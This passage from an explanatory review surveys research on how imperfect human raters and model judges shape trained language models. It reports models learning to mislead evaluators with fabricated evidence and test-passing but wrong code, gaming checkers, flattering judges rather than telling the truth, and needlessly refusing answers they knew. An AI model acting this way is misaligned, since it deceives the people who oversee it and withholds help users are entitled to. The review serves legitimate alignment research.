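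Companies often check quality by measuring whether raters agree. That catches a careless individual, but in the second refund office 70% of raters would agree on the false reply. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) suggests that strain may shift raters who work under the same conditions in the same direction, so their agreement wouldn't reveal the error. A similar argument applies to panels of language-model judges, but for strained raters it is a hypothesis, and the paper doesn't measure a correlation.

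### A test with human evaluators

The best-known experiment on the whole chain is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained language models on rewards meant to imitate human judgment, then asked people to check the models' answers from before and after training.

One task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (word pieces). The model chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. The researchers trained it with two reward models in turn, one fitted to people's evaluations of such arguments and one to general preferences from Chatbot Arena. In the other task, the model wrote programs. The researchers had found that people checked a program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests in the dataset.

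For each task, evaluators judged outputs for 250 questions without knowing which version of the model had written each output. The 35 evaluators for the reading task were experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors. They could see the passage and had three minutes per question. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests.

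| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval (percentage points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Wrong human verdicts, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The last row gives the evaluators' false-acceptance rate a, measured on questions that both versions got wrong. It rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with the task-specific reward, and the evaluators' verdicts became less accurate than chance.

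The evaluators spent at least as much time on the trained models' output as on the originals'. They used the full three minutes for both versions on the reading task and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. Most evaluators still made more errors when judging the trained models. The trained reading model fabricated more convincing evidence and kept its argument consistent, where the original had sometimes contradicted itself. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' tests. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, while the original model's more readable program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

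As a control, the researchers trained models on actual correctness and had people check 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, and the false-acceptance rate increased much less than it had with the flawed reward. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the larger increase. The answer-key control in Zhou's self-play experiment also pointed to a flawed reward.

Evaluators also stated their confidence, but their pay gave them reason to overstate it. For programs, a verdict stated with certainty earned $9 if correct and $1 if wrong, a verdict at 75% confidence earned $4 or $2, and "unsure" earned $2. An evaluator who was 60% sure could therefore expect $5.80 from claiming certainty, $3.20 from claiming 75% confidence and $2 from answering "unsure". Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't a proper scoring rule and warn against reading the answers as probabilities. The yes-or-no verdicts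 are safer to use, since evaluators still earned the most on average by choosing the answer they thought more likely.

### The critique

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll tried to build on this work and found problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). In the reading task, the reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument without the passage, so they could score whether an argument sounded right but could not check it.

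The language model was similarly handicapped because the training code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, the model learned to give the same letter (A or B) about 98% of the time. A model that can't find the right answer can raise its reward only by arguing better, so these faults would be expected to enlarge the effect that the experiment measured.

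The programming task had a milder version of the problem. The code shortened about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense code that evaluators found hard to read.

They corrected one of the three experiments, the reading task with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy then rose with the reward during training, from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, it had stayed near 50%, about what guessing would achieve.

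They also ran the new setup with passages again shortened or missing. Accuracy stayed close to guessing, so the full passages account for most of the improvement. But the original pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell, didn't return. In their summary, the critics attribute that pattern entirely to the missing information, but their own test suggests that changing the model or the prompting was enough to remove it. Their definition is also stricter than the human result, because it requires accuracy to fall, while Wen and colleagues had reported rising approval with nearly flat correctness.

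#### What each side accepts

Chandna and colleagues agree that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. They say this is clear in theory and has happened in deployed products trained on users' reactions. But they doubt that the experiment shows how often it happens in ordinary training on paid annotators' judgments, and they think the reported effects are probably much too large.

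Wen and colleagues told their critics that they had limited the information deliberately, since real evaluators don't have time to check long texts either. The first author added that the human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole story. The critics replied that those judges had other aids for checking an argument, and that the original paper never mentions the restriction. Wen and colleagues later responded that shortened inputs are common in widely used training software. They still described the effect as unintended, but accepted that others might disagree about what counts as unintended.

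The defense is partly right about weak supervision, because raters who don't read the source do reward arguments they can't check. But it doesn't justify also hiding the passage from the language model, which made honest improvement nearly impossible. Developers normally let a model read the text it is being trained to answer questions about.

#### What remains of the human evidence

The measurements of the evaluators are still valid. People who had the passage and a financial incentive to judge correctly accepted many more wrong answers from the trained models than from the original ones. For the reading task, this shows what happens when training rewards persuasion and the model has little chance to learn the truth. It can't show how strong the effect is when the model could also raise its reward by being right.

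The critique applies less to the programming result, because the reward came from running the programs and most of the problem descriptions were complete. But that result depends on only ten evaluators, and the difference in their error rates barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.049). Nobody has rerun the experiment without the length limits.

The critics' corrected experiment doesn't settle the question about human evaluators either, because the critics didn't repeat that part of the study. Their improved model was still wrong on 28% of the questions. We don't know whether people given three minutes would catch those errors more or less often than the original model's, since a model can become more accurate overall while also becoming more convincing when it is wrong.

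## What do trained models take from a flawed judge?

The scoring formulas identify which report scores highest, but a model has to learn to give that report from a limited number of verdicts, then do the same on questions nobody has judged. Recent experiments suggest that models pick up little of what a judge gets right or wrong about single answers. They do pick up its errors about a whole kind of question or style of answer, and can exaggerate them.

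### Teaching a model when to abstain

Yue and Vance (2026) provide the most detailed evidence in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B in 814 runs to answer short factual questions from memory or say "I don't know". An accepted answer scored 1, a rejected one 0 and "I don't know" 0.5, so answering had the higher expected score only if the chance of acceptance was above one half. Each run used 750 training questions and lasted 120 steps. The researchers then tested the model on about 750 other questions.

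The researchers compared many graders, including an ordinary answer key. Five were judge models that graded without seeing the correct answer. These had 8 to 13 billion parameters, about the same size as the models in training. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much stronger model, also judged without the correct answer, and one of the small judges graded again with it. The researchers also built artificial graders and inserted their errors by hand.

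Each small judge returned a probability that an answer was correct. With an acceptance threshold of 0.5, the judge Qwen3.5-9B accepted 70–80% of the untrained models' answers, many of them wrong, and the models trained with it almost never abstained. The researchers therefore raised the threshold until a judge accepted only 50% or 35% of the answers. They also tried a milder threshold, at which the judge accepted as many answers as the answer key marked correct.

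If a judge is strict enough, it will reject right answers, however accurate it is. On PopQA, a set of questions about facts such as capitals, directors and authors, 83% of Llama's answers were right, so any judge that accepts only 35% of Llama's answers must reject at least 58% of the right ones. When the judge Qwen3.5-9B was set to accept 35%, it accepted only answers to which it gave a probability above 0.98. It rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it gave that answer a probability of 0.96.

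### Verdicts on single answers

The models learned wrong answers that a judge had accepted, but mostly on the questions they were trained on. On those questions, a judge accepted wrong answers from the model trained against it 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions, the difference was 3 points.

For a cleaner test, Yue and Vance built a grader that accepted an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers, chosen by a formula with no pattern a model could detect. The models memorized which wrong answers the grader accepted. After training, it accepted 83–85% of their wrong answers to training questions but only 35–36% of their wrong answers to new questions, about the rate expected by chance.

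Trained models didn't pick up much from correct verdicts either. A model trained with the answer key might have learned which of its own answers to trust. To test this, the researchers compared it with the untrained model using a simple rule: sample 32 answers to each question and abstain on the questions where the samples agreed least. Both models abstained on the same number of questions.

A right answer earned 100 points and an abstention 50. Models trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below the rule on average. Those trained by Sonnet scored 0.3 points above it, and those trained by the judge with the reference answer scored 1.0 above, but neither of these two differences was distinguishable from zero. The researchers also followed each question individually and estimated that a grader's knowledge corrected about one answer in a hundred.

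They explain that a reward can only select among answers the model already gives, and that the grader isn't available when the model answers a new question. Training still saves computation, because the model learns to do in one attempt what the rule needs 32 samples to do.

Errors that followed a visible pattern spread much further. The table compares how large several effects were on new questions and on training questions.

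| Grader's error | Effect on new questions, as a share of the effect in training |
|---|---|
| Accepts arbitrary wrong answers | 1% |
| Accepts wrong answers that other judges reject | 9% |
| Rejects right answers because the judge is strict | 17–27% |
| Accepts long wrong answers | 67% |
| Rejects most right answers to certain kinds of question | 77–87% |

The result for long answers helps reconcile this study with Zhou's self-play experiment, in which wrong answers became more convincing on new problems too. A model can reuse a convincing style on any question, but giving the wrong name for one film director helps only on that question.

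### Twelve verdicts on former states

Before training, all 32 of Llama's sampled answers correctly named Rome as the capital of the Roman Empire. After training with Qwen3.5-9B at the 35% setting, it said "I don't know". It also stopped answering questions about the capitals of Yugoslavia, Austria-Hungary and South Vietnam, but still named the capital of Kazakhstan.

Yue and Vance measured the loss with a list of 270 former states and 65 present-day ones, none of which appeared in training. Before training, Llama correctly named the capitals of 187 former states and all 65 present-day ones. After training, it refused to give 98% of those former-state capitals and 1% of the present-day ones.

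The training data contained only 17 questions about the capitals of former states. Llama answered twelve correctly, and the judge rejected eleven of those answers. Three other judges at the same setting had similar effects, with refusal rates of 89–94% for Llama. Qwen's rates were 53–82% across the four judges.

Strictness alone couldn't explain this. When the researchers graded with the answer key but rejected right answers at random, often enough to produce the same amount of abstention, Llama refused to answer 50% of the questions about capitals of former states.

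To find the cause, they copied another judge's rejections into a fixed list and changed only the verdicts on the twelve right answers. The table shows how many former-state capitals outside the training set the models then refused, averaged over two runs.

| Right answers rejected, out of twelve | Refused by Llama | Refused by Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
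| 12 | 97% | 76% |

Individual runs varied. The two Llama runs with no rejections lost 9% and 54%, but for both models, each run with all twelve rejected lost more than either run with none. Refusals of present-day capitals stayed between 1% and 6%. The researchers then repeated the test with a grader about as lenient as the answer key. Changing its twelve verdicts from acceptance to rejection raised Llama's refusals from 5% to 90%, averaged over three runs each.

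The reward for abstaining helps explain why the models refused almost all questions about former states, even though the judges accepted some right answers to them. At the 35% setting, the judges accepted 13–45% of the models' right answers about former states and 54–92% of those about present-day states. If a model could tell only which kind of state a question was about, it would earn the most reward by answering every present-day question and refusing every former-state question, where its chance of acceptance is below one half.

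Llama came close to doing this. It refused 62–95% of the former-state capitals that its own judge would have accepted. OLMo-2, as a judge, would have rejected 46% of Llama's right answers about present-day states, but the models trained on its judgments refused only 5% of them.

Four rejections out of twelve may have been enough because Llama had not answered the other five former-state questions correctly. A grader that accepted only eight right answers would have accepted fewer than half of Llama's 17 answers.

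The loss extended beyond capitals. The 2,569 new PopQA questions included some of the form "In what country is X?" Models trained with the strict judges refused 83% of those that Llama had answered correctly and consistently, compared with 42% for models trained with random rejections and 3% for models trained with the answer key.

Using a panel of judges didn't solve the problem. When the verdict was the majority vote of five judges, at the same strictness, Llama refused to answer 95% of the questions about former-state capitals and Qwen refused 85%. The judges tended to make the same mistakes. When one judge rejected a correct PopQA answer, at least two of three other judges also rejected it 76–88% of the time.

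### A loss that ordinary tests miss

Training with the strict Qwen3.5-9B judge changed whether the Llama models answered, but left most of their knowledge intact. When Yue and Vance prevented these models from writing "I don't know", the models correctly named 94% of the former-state capitals they had refused to name.

Training with the strict judges moved refusals from some kinds of question to others, so the total stayed about the same, and a developer who checked only accuracy and the abstention rate wouldn't have noticed the shift. Across all the test questions, models trained with the strict judges refused to answer 25.5 questions per hundred that they knew the answer to, compared with 26.6 for models trained with random rejections at the same overall abstention rate.

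A developer might well choose the milder setting. With Qwen3.5-9B as the judge, Llama gave wrong answers to 6% of new PopQA questions instead of 18%, while its overall score fell only from 81.7 to 81.0. But it refused an average of 42% of the questions about former-state capitals, with the five runs ranging from 10% to 68%. The researchers found this problem only because they counted refusals by kind of question. Two of the four judges caused little loss at this setting.

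Even an answer key can cause such losses. On NQ-open, a set of questions people typed into a search engine, the key listed only a few accepted wordings, so it rejected 37–39% of right answers. The rejections affected all kinds of questions, and the models learned to refuse in general. Four of six Qwen runs ended up answering "I don't know" to every question. When forced to answer, those four got only 4% of questions right, compared with 26% for the untrained model, so here training had damaged knowledge as well.

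The study's results may not generalize far because it covers short factual questions and fairly small models. The finding that knowledge mostly survives also depends on the training method, which penalized models for moving away from their original behavior. Without that penalty, 22–94% of answers to new questions changed, and accuracy fell by about half in two Llama runs.

The researchers also tried the work on open-ended requests, some of them harmful. The judges' wrongful rejections of those requests didn't concentrate on particular categories, so that task couldn't test whether such errors spread. In 446 further runs with three smaller models, judges' rejections again spread to new questions, but more weakly.

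### Rewarding agreement with earlier answers

Since a grader's knowledge added so little, Yue and Vance tried a grader with none. Before training, they sampled 32 answers to each question from the untrained model. If at least 20 agreed, they used that answer as the key. Otherwise, they rewarded only "I don't know."

Across six combinations of model and question set, this method scored an average of 0.2 points below the answer key, with a 95% interval from 1.1 below to 0.7 above. Qwen refused only 9% of the former-state capitals it had known, and Llama refused only 11%. The method doesn't use a judge, so it can't transfer a judge's doubts about former states.

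It failed in one of the six combinations, Qwen on TriviaQA, where it scored 3.4 points below the answer key. Qwen was overconfident on these questions. About 29 of its 32 samples had to agree before its answer was right half the time, compared with 8 to 23 in the other combinations. When 20 to 25 samples agreed, the answer was right 47% of the time, so abstaining would have scored slightly higher. But the grader always accepted such answers, and the model learned to answer nearly everything.

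Requiring 27 matching samples instead of 20 restored the score. However, a developer needs some correct answers to find that number, and with 100 labeled questions, estimates of it for Qwen on TriviaQA ranged from 15 to 31. Better graders still helped. On average, models trained with Sonnet as the grader scored 2.0 points higher than models trained on self-agreement, and those trained with the judge that saw the reference answer scored 3.1 points higher.

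Other researchers have instead measured self-agreement by taking a new vote among the model's answers as training proceeds. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes why this can work even when the majority is often wrong. In one study, only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start, but 92% of the rewards were. If three of eight attempts agree on a wrong answer and the other five give five different wrong answers, the vote wrongly rewards the three but correctly rejects the five.

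Training can make the model agree with itself more without making it right more often. In one run that Gupta and Joshi describe, the share of correct rewards fell from roughly 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps while the reward kept rising. In another study, the share of correct attempts fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. Yue and Vance took their vote once, before training, and stopped after 120 steps, so their result doesn't show that repeated self-grading is safe.

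### When random errors only slow learning

Most studies of wrong verdicts use tasks such as mathematics or programming, in which the model must answer. If a judge randomly rejects a fraction a of right answers and accepts a fraction b of wrong ones, the best answer stays the same as long as a + b is less than 1. The errors only slow learning, because they shrink the average reward advantage of a right answer over a wrong one from 1 to 1 − a − b, which is 0.6 if both rates are 0.2.

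In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write short programs. For each problem, they deliberately reversed the test results of all attempts together with a given probability. At rates up to 20%, the average score stayed within one percentage point of training with correct results, and at 30% it was about two points lower, though the intervals allow for larger losses. Performance dropped substantially at 40%.

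Other kinds of random error lower scores more. Reversing the result of each attempt independently at a rate of 10% reduced the best score from 0.900 to 0.864. The effect also depends on the base model. Gupta and Joshi report that a Qwen model lost about four points when rewards were reversed on 40% of mathematics questions, while a Llama model's training collapsed at 30%.

Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a problem came up, so no lasting blind spot could form. They also replaced the tests with language-model judges that predicted the test results. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. Each judge was used in a single run, and the two differed in both how often they erred and the kinds of errors they made, so the gap can't be attributed to either difference.

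### When systematic errors stop or reverse learning

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, separated the two by adding chosen errors to a perfect checker. They trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With a correct checker, accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%.

| Error added to the checker | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Random acceptances or rejections | slower, with a similar final result |
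| Rejects right answers in a common format | slower, with a similar final result |
| Rejects right answers written in English | much slower |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right one | improvement stops early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | improvement stops early |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | accuracy falls almost to zero |

The two words had different effects because of the behavior that came with them. When an answer contained "Certainly", the model usually went on to do the arithmetic properly. But once every attempt contained the word, they all earned the full reward, and the model had nothing left to learn from.

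In answers containing "python", the model imitated computer code and then made up the output. For the sum above, it wrote −33.054 instead of the correct 79.637. Each reward for such an answer made the model less likely to do the arithmetic properly.

Egashira and colleagues measured this difference before training by comparing how the correct checker would score answers with the rewarded feature and the model's other attempts at the same question. They tested many three-word phrases. Common phrases that went with worse answers caused collapse, while those that went with better answers usually caused an early stop. Rare phrases that went with worse answers tended to disappear.

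A checker's initial error rate was a poor predictor of training results. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer wrongly accepted fewer answers than one that accepted them on both sides. But it produced worse results, probably because it pushed the model to guess consistently too high or too low.

False rejections mostly caused delays because the models found another way to earn the reward. When the checker rejected English, the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and the OLMo model inserted repeated words that interfered with the language detector. Yue and Vance's models had no similar workaround because they could reword an answer but not change the country they were asked about, so saying "I don't know" was their only reliable way to earn any reward.

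### How accurate a judge has to be

In *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested language-model judges on 2,000 answers, half of them correct, and then used four of the judges to train a small model on mathematics. The judges had a reference answer to compare with. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, training with the judges that were 61% and 81% accurate made the model worse, while training with those that were 92% and 95% accurate improved it.

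Random errors can't easily explain the harm from the 81% judge. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, an accuracy of 0.81 gives 1 − a − b = 0.62, so the model should still have improved, only more slowly. Yan and colleagues attribute the harm to bias in the weaker judges' rewards. But they trained only one model, and their results don't show where between 81% and 92% accuracy the harm turns into a benefit.

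Without the reference answer, most judges did much worse. One judge's accuracy fell from 92% to 74%, and none of the twelve tested this way exceeded about 80%. The judges were models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. Accuracy on a fixed set of answers is also an incomplete test, because a model in training changes its answers as it learns what the judge accepts.

### When a stronger model learns from a weaker one

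A capable model might not learn the mistakes of a less capable supervisor, because it can already do the task better. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, an OpenAI team (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) tested this by training a large model on labels from a smaller one. They compared it with the same large model trained on correct labels to measure how much of the gap between the small model and the correctly trained one it recovered. For example, if the small model scores 60%, and the large model scores 70% with the small model's labels and 80% with correct labels, it has recovered half of the gap.

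On 22 language tasks, the largest models often recovered more than half. When predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer, as reward models do, models usually recovered only about 10%. The larger model therefore outperformed its supervisor but also copied some of its errors.

Longer training could make the copying worse. When the supervisor was much weaker, accuracy often rose and then fell before the model had seen every example once. With unlimited data, a model trained this way would eventually reproduce its supervisor's labels perfectly and recover none of the gap.

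Larger models copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did, which surprised the researchers because larger models have more capacity to imitate. One possible reason is that a small model's errors are hard for another model to predict from a limited number of examples.

Burns and colleagues tested this with artificial errors. Some supervisors used only part of the information available to the larger model, so the larger model could reproduce their mistakes exactly. Others made random mistakes, and a third group made both kinds. The harder the errors were to imitate, the further the larger model surpassed its supervisor.

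They also tried rewarding the larger model for confidence in its own predictions, even when these contradicted the labels. With the weakest supervisor and the largest model, the typical share of the gap recovered on the language tasks rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method sometimes helped even when the errors were easy to imitate, but it didn't work everywhere.

A theoretical follow-up, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), derives limits on the stronger model's accuracy and calibration. It concludes that the supervisor must be accurate and well calibrated, and that developers should avoid training too long on the supervisor's labels.

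These results fit the pattern in Yue and Vance's experiments, where scattered errors did not spread to other questions but errors about a recognizable kind of question did. Greater capability could therefore help, because a stronger model has more knowledge of its own to fall back on, or hurt, because it may detect patterns in a supervisor's errors that a weaker model would miss. Burns and colleagues warn that future models will probably be very good at predicting human judgments, so they may copy human errors more easily than the models in these tests copied a small model's errors.

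## Does training on a judge's verdicts produce a model that predicts the judge or one that tells the truth?

Predicting a flawed judge's verdict earns the highest reward, but training doesn't search every possible way of answering for the one that scores highest. It adjusts a model until its answers score well on the training questions, and several rules may achieve that, such as saying what is true or saying what the judge will accept. Wherever the judge is right, these two rules give the same answer and earn the same reward, so we can't tell from the reward which one the model has learned. They give different answers on questions that the judge gets wrong.

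### Two policies with the same score

In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagines a developer who trains an AI to make money and also to answer questions, such as why Alice has just wired $1,000 to the developer's account. The developer trains the question-answering only on questions that people can answer reliably. Christiano hopes the AI will learn what he calls the intended policy, which is to put what it has worked out about the world into words. An AI with this policy that bought a stock because it expected a merger would mention the merger when someone asked about the purchase.

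The AI may instead learn the instrumental policy, which gives whatever answer scores best, for example by predicting what a person would say. This policy answers well as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one, but nothing keeps its answers accurate on questions too hard for people to judge.

For the refund agent, the honest policy reports the credence p and the judge-predicting policy reports the acceptance probability r, so their expected Brier penalties differ by (p − r)². For a routine refund with a clear record, p and r may both be 0.99, and the two policies score the same. For a refund with an error message that the judge can't see, p may be 0.3 and r 0.8, and predicting the judge lowers the expected penalty by 0.25. If the training data contain no refunds like that, the reward doesn't favor either policy, and the customer can't tell which one the agent learned until such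 a refund occurs.

After seven years of talking with machine-learning researchers, Christiano had the impression that many of the optimists expected capable models to end up with the honest policy. Many alignment researchers were very skeptical.

### The diamond in the vault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) turned this disagreement into a research problem. Latent knowledge is information that a model uses but doesn't report. In their example, an AI operates the machinery of a vault to protect a diamond. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. The AI then looks for actions whose predicted video looks good to a person.

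Some action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might end with a thief swapping the diamond for a convincing fake, and the predicted video would look fine. But to predict that video correctly, the predictor must have represented the theft somewhere in its calculations. The developers therefore add a second output, the reporter, which can use those calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train the reporter on scenes simple enough for people to label with confidence.

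Christiano and his coauthors describe two reporters that this training could produce. The *direct translator* finds the part of the predictor's calculations that represents the diamond and puts it into words. The *human simulator* uses only the actions and the video to work out what a person who saw them would believe.

| Scene | Is the diamond there? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
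| Training: the thief fails to get in | yes | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| Training: the thief clumsily blocks the camera and takes it | no | "No" | "No" |
| Later: the thief leaves a fake that nobody could detect | no | "No" | "Yes" |

Better labels can rule out some reporters that simulate a human observer. Suppose one person operates the vault, tries to fool the others, and then labels the scene. If the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of, the operator might exploit one that the observers don't check, so they conclude that nothing happened. A reporter that imitates the observers would then lose reward because its answer would contradict the operator's label. But a reporter that simulates a more thorough observer, who checks all 100, would still match every label. It would fail only when the AI exploits something that no person understands, and no person can label those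 scenes. With AI assistants, the operator could label more scenes correctly, but still not all of them.

### Which rule is simpler?

When two rules fit the training data equally well, which one the model learns depends on the learning method's inductive bias, its tendency to find some kinds of rule before others. Neural networks tend to fit simpler functions earlier in training, according to research cited in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026). A developer might therefore hope that honesty is the simpler rule.

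For a large enough predictor, the human simulator is a simpler rule than the direct translator. The translator has to specify how the predictor represents each thing people ask about, which gets more complicated as the predictor grows. If the predictor represents the room as a vast number of particles, for example, the translator has to specify which arrangements of particles count as a diamond. The simulator may seem more complicated at first because it needs a whole model of how people draw conclusions from video. But it doesn't use the particles, so its size depends only on how complicated people's reasoning is.

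Christiano and colleagues make this precise with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. They imagine people in this world who see only the total number of live cells in each large block. These people talk about a few kinds of object, such as one that moves diagonally, while the predictor tracks individual cells. The translator must contain an object's exact pattern of cells to answer questions about it, so the translator's length grows in proportion to the size of the pattern. The simulator needs only the rules by which people expect objects to behave, whose length grows more slowly. If the objects are large enough, the simulator may be the shorter program.

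Christiano also suggested that an AI that already predicts people for its main task can reuse that ability to predict their answers. This applies to language models, which first learn by predicting human-written text. But preventing this reuse wouldn't be enough, because the reporter could still learn its own model of human judgment.

Other penalties, such as one on computation, might favor honesty more reliably. The translator may need less computation because it can look up what the predictor has already worked out, while the simulator has to reason from the video again. A computation penalty fails if the training scenes are easy to reason about, but Christiano and his coauthors thought it more promising than a complexity penalty. They left open whether harder training scenes could make it work.

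The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, offered prizes for ways to train a model to report what it knows rather than what a human would believe, and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* describes a winning proposal in which a thief raises a screen in front of the camera, showing a film of the untouched room. The thief takes one second to raise it, then half a second, then a quarter, until the screen goes up between two frames. At that point the human simulator, which gives the answer a person watching the video would give, switches from "stolen" to "safe", although almost nothing in the room has changed. Developers could penalize such jumps. The organizers' counterexample is a predictor that stores its picture of the world as sentences. Adding the word "not" barely changes the stored text but can reverse its meaning, so the answers of an honest reporter, which says what the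 predictor knows, would jump too.

These counterexamples show only that a method could fail. The researchers rejected a method as soon as they found one conceivable case that broke it, because they wanted a method that would still work for AI systems far more capable than people. They didn't estimate how often training would produce a human simulator. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that a method exists that works in every case.

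### What wrong labels add

So far, the labels have all been correct. If the labelers make mistakes that a model can predict, the human simulator reproduces those mistakes and scores higher than the direct translator. Training then produces the direct translator only if the inductive bias favors it enough to outweigh the difference in score.

A rough calculation shows how quickly the judge's mistakes can cancel the honest rule's advantage in simplicity. Suppose training favors the rule with the smallest total length, counting the bits needed to state the rule and the bits needed to record the verdicts it fails to predict. Suppose also that the honest rule is 1,000 bits shorter than the rule that predicts the judge, and that on each question the judge predictably gets wrong, the honest rule gives the judge's verdict a probability of 1% while the judge-predicting rule gives it 99%. The honest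 rule then needs log₂(99), or about 6.6, more bits for each such question, so it loses its advantage after about 150 of them. If 1% of the labels are wrong in this way, that takes about 15,000 labels.

Random mistakes don't have this effect, because neither rule can predict them. Each mistake adds the same number of bits to both rules' totals, so the honest rule keeps its 1,000-bit lead however many labels the developer collects.

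Christiano and colleagues similarly estimated that if a reporter can learn to be honest from 10,000 examples, developers can tolerate an error rate well below one in 10,000. They regarded mistaken labels as more manageable than an inductive bias toward the simulator, partly because developers could discard or recheck any small group of labels with unusually large influence. This could plausibly work for stray mistakes, but it would be much harder with a judge who wrongly accepts 40% of false claims, like the one in the refund example.

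Even when a judge knows all the answers, a model trained on the judge's verdicts may learn to predict something other than the truth. A reader of Christiano's post pointed out that a correct answer can take many forms, so a model trained to match human answers has to predict which wording a person would choose. Christiano agreed that the training had to avoid plain imitation. He had already proposed penalizing an answer only when it is unambiguously worse than another.

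### Why honesty might win anyway

The optimists' best argument is that a language model's knowledge of the world may be easier to use than a detailed model of one judge. Harris and colleagues cite research in which models could estimate whether their own answers were right, and in which their internal states indicated whether a statement was true even when the text was misleading. They also cite OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments, in which a large model learned from a smaller model's labels. The large model recovered more of the truth if the researchers first trained it, without labels, on material related to the task. One explanation is that this extra training made the relevant concept more prominent, so that "label the true ones" became an easier rule to find than "label the ones the small model would label".

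A related argument is that a model trained on a great deal of text can already answer in many ways, including as an honest expert or as a flatterer, and reinforcement learning strengthens some of these and weakens others. If the model already tends to answer as an honest expert, and those answers receive most of the rewards, a few mistaken verdicts shouldn't displace that tendency. Consistent with this, random errors mostly just slowed learning in the experiments on mathematics and programming described earlier.

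Unlike noise, a consistent bias in the judge favors predicting the judge over telling the truth. When the judge correctly accepts a true answer, it rewards both honesty and judge-prediction, but when it makes a predictable mistake, it rewards only judge-prediction. No verdict favors honesty over an accurate prediction of the judge, so over many verdicts the balance can only shift toward judge-prediction. Harris and colleagues give sycophancy as an example, because "agree with the user" is a simple rule that earns a lot of reward.

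Whether an error counts as noise also depends on the model that learns from it. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove this for students that learn linearly from their supervisors' labels. Such a student inherits the errors it can represent and filters out the rest. One of their examples compares two situations in which the supervisors' average squared error is 5. The student's error is 6 if it can represent the supervisors' largest errors and 3 if it can't, and nothing else accounts for the difference. Large language models don't learn linearly, so these numbers don't apply to them.

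A model might also learn neither to predict the judge nor to tell the truth. Yue and Vance's models learned from strict judges to avoid questions about former states, which is a cruder rule than either honesty or accurate simulation of the judge.

Harris and colleagues tried to make a model learn the judge's bias separately from the truth. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to classify a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem as correct or incorrect. Correcting a wrong answer earned 1 point. Agreeing with it earned between 0.5 and 1.5 points, depending on how suggestible the simulated evaluator was. If all these values are equally likely, a model with no information about the evaluator earns as much on average from agreeing as from correcting.

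In one version of the training, each prompt stated how suggestible the evaluator was. The researchers then tested the model with a description of a strict evaluator, which it had never seen in training. Its accuracy was 73.8%, compared with 51.5% for a model trained without descriptions and 48.4% for one whose descriptions didn't match the evaluator. Three of the nine runs didn't reduce the original model's habit of agreeing. The method also requires developers to know how their judge errs, and they knew this here because the task was easy.

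### A separate reward for confessing

OpenAI has tried to change the task so that honesty is the easiest way to satisfy even a weak judge. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) presents the method as an early proof of concept, based on experiments by Joglekar and colleagues. After answering a request, the model is told to write a confession that lists the requirements its answer should have met, explains whether it met each one, and mentions any uncertainties or judgment calls. A judge model without access to the true labels then scores the confession for honesty alone. The confession doesn't affect the score for the original answer, so a model that cheated can keep the reward for cheating and earn another for admitting it.

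Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why they expect confession training to work even if the judge can be fooled. On a hard programming problem, an honest attempt might have a 10% chance of passing the tests and a trick a 50% chance, so the trick earns more on average. If denying the trick would also fool the confession judge half the time, an honest confession still earns more as long as the judge accepts it more than half the time. This may be easy to achieve, because the model can show how the trick worked.

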